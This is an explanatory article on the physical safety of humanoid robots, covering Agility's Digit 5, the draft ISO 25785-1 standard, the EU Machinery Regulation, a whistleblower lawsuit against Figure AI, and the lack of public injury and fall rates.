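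Researchers cited by Ding and colleagues have trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely, so that the robot can act before a safe stop becomes impossible. This could prevent some falls, but the network outputs a probability and can be wrong.

A broad wheeled base would avoid much of the risk of falling because it stays upright without power. Humanoids with legs are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Buyers should have a good reason to choose legs for a flat factory floor.

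### A standard due in 2028

Existing standards leave a gap for humanoid robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must balance, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It will cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early version that experts are still reviewing. In September 2026 it had not yet gone to a vote of the 89 countries entitled to take part, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year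 timetable. That would put publication in 2028. A second part, on installing these robots in a workplace, will follow.

European law will change sooner. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and creates a high-risk category for safety functions that use AI, according to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*. An independent body must assess products in this category, whereas manufacturers can certify most other machinery themselves. The category covers systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, so a company might argue that it excludes a model that stops learning before sale.

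Agility plans to sell Digit 5 in the EU, where the robot will need to meet the new law. Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, and its response to them is a safety function, so whether it counts as high-risk depends on how broadly that category is defined. If the robot goes on sale in 2027, assessors will have no finished standard for robots of its kind when they judge how it stops and balances.

### Where humanoids work

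By September 2026, Agility had robots at nine customer sites, including sites run by the car-parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing business. The robots had worked more than 65,000 hours in total, Claims Journal reports. Tesla and Figure AI are also introducing humanoids into warehouses and production lines, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *חשש גובר מהשלכות כניסת רובוטים*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

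Agility has not said how many Digits are at work, but the fleet is probably small. Eleven robots each working 2,000 hours a year would reach the 65,000 hours in about three years. One Digit loads parts into an industrial washer at Schaeffler's plant in South Carolina, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. Agility's revenue in 2025 was about $1.8 million, though it says it has about $300 million in orders.

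These robots do not share their space with people. Agility Robotics says in an account of its safety work that every Digit in the field operates behind physical barriers, though it told a US Senate committee that Digit does repetitive work "alongside human coworkers". Some of the barriers are only waist-high, according to an interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*.

Digit 5 is supposed to work without barriers. When its cameras and other sensors detect someone, it can move away, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers the response if the person gets too close. Agility calls this "cooperative safety", which it defines as sharing a space with people at a safe distance. Safety therefore depends on keeping that distance, which requires the AI to detect people reliably. If it mistakes a crouching worker for a box, the safety controller may not trigger a response.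 Agility says that developers should measure how often such AI models fail, but it has not published that figure for Digit 5.

The first customers should receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, though in August eWeek had reported December 2026. Until Digit 5 arrives, Agility's customers have only robots that need barriers, so the 65,000 hours are good evidence that Digit can move boxes and parts but very weak evidence about how it behaves around people.

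### Who is controlling the robot

Software may control a humanoid robot's movements, or a person may direct it remotely. A remote operator can prevent accidents that the software would have caused, as safety monitors could in Tesla's robotaxis. Suppose a company reports 1,000 hours of housework without an injury, but people directed the robot for 900 of them. Only the other 100 hours are evidence about the software's decisions, and they are too few to rule out an average of one injury every 34 hours.

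A remotely operated robot can still fall. The operator may decide where it walks, but onboard software has to keep it upright, including when the connection drops.

Robots are harder to make safe in homes than in factories because they may meet small children, pets and stairs, and nobody there has had safety training. ISO 25785-1 won't cover homes because it is limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots, including those in homes. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says the way into the home is through industry. Starting in industry is sensible, but a good factory record would not show whether a robot is safe around a toddler.

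### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), he says Figure fired him that September, days after he made his most direct safety complaints. He had warned senior executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

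Gruendel also alleges that Figure dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). His complaint claims that the Figure 02 robot hit with more than 20 times the force at which people begin to feel pain (Mike Kalil, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*). Investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the suit (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

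Figure denies the claims. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will contest the suit, according to AllMind, a news summary service. No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported since.

Even if the force measurements are accurate, they don't show that the robot is unsafe in use. Many ordinary factory arms could also break a skull, which is why they work behind fences. Without a fence, Figure's robots need another way to avoid hitting someone that hard. According to the complaint, they had no reliable way to sense a person nearby, which would be a much more serious fault in a home than in a fenced work area. A court could decide why Figure fired Gruendel without deciding whether its robots are safe. Outsiders would learn more about the robots' safety from the impact tests and the company's safety plans.

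### Injuries without a rate

The best-known incidents with humanoids happened in public places or at demonstrations. Kikar HaShabbat reports that a robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, kicked a child, who was not seriously hurt according to official reports. It also reports that a service robot at a restaurant in California went out of control, hit a table and sent dishes and food towards the diners. In September 2026, Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* described a Chinese robot that kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand, but did not hurt him.

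Adevărul also describes a robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, that made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. The video doesn't show whether the robot reacted by itself, followed a programmed routine or had a remote operator, so without the control logs, the incident tells us little about autonomous robots.

These cases show that humanoids can hit people, but not how often they do. Outsiders can't calculate an injury rate because neither the number of injuries nor the hours worked is public for humanoids as a whole. They also can't calculate one for robotaxi companies that keep their mileage private.

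American employers must report the most serious workplace injuries to the federal safety agency, OSHA, but they don't have to publish how long their robots ran. Viral videos don't fill this gap, because people share clips of a robot kicking and not the thousands of hours when nothing happens. Driverless-car companies must report their crashes to the federal government, but humanoid makers have no similar duty to report falls and collisions.

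Agility has not published how many injuries or falls occurred during its 65,000 hours. Even if nobody had been hurt, the rule of three would support only an injury rate below about one per 22,000 hours, and only for robots behind barriers. A useful record would separate hours near people from hours behind a barrier, and autonomous work from remote operation.

Falls would be the best place to start, because they can be counted while the robots are still behind barriers, without putting anyone at risk. Suppose a humanoid falls once every 1,000 hours and, without barriers, has someone within reach 5% of the time. It would fall near a person about once every 20,000 hours. Diez has spoken of warehouses with 150 robots, and Agility says Digit 5 can work 20 hours a day. If 150 robots worked those hours, one would fall near someone about once a week.
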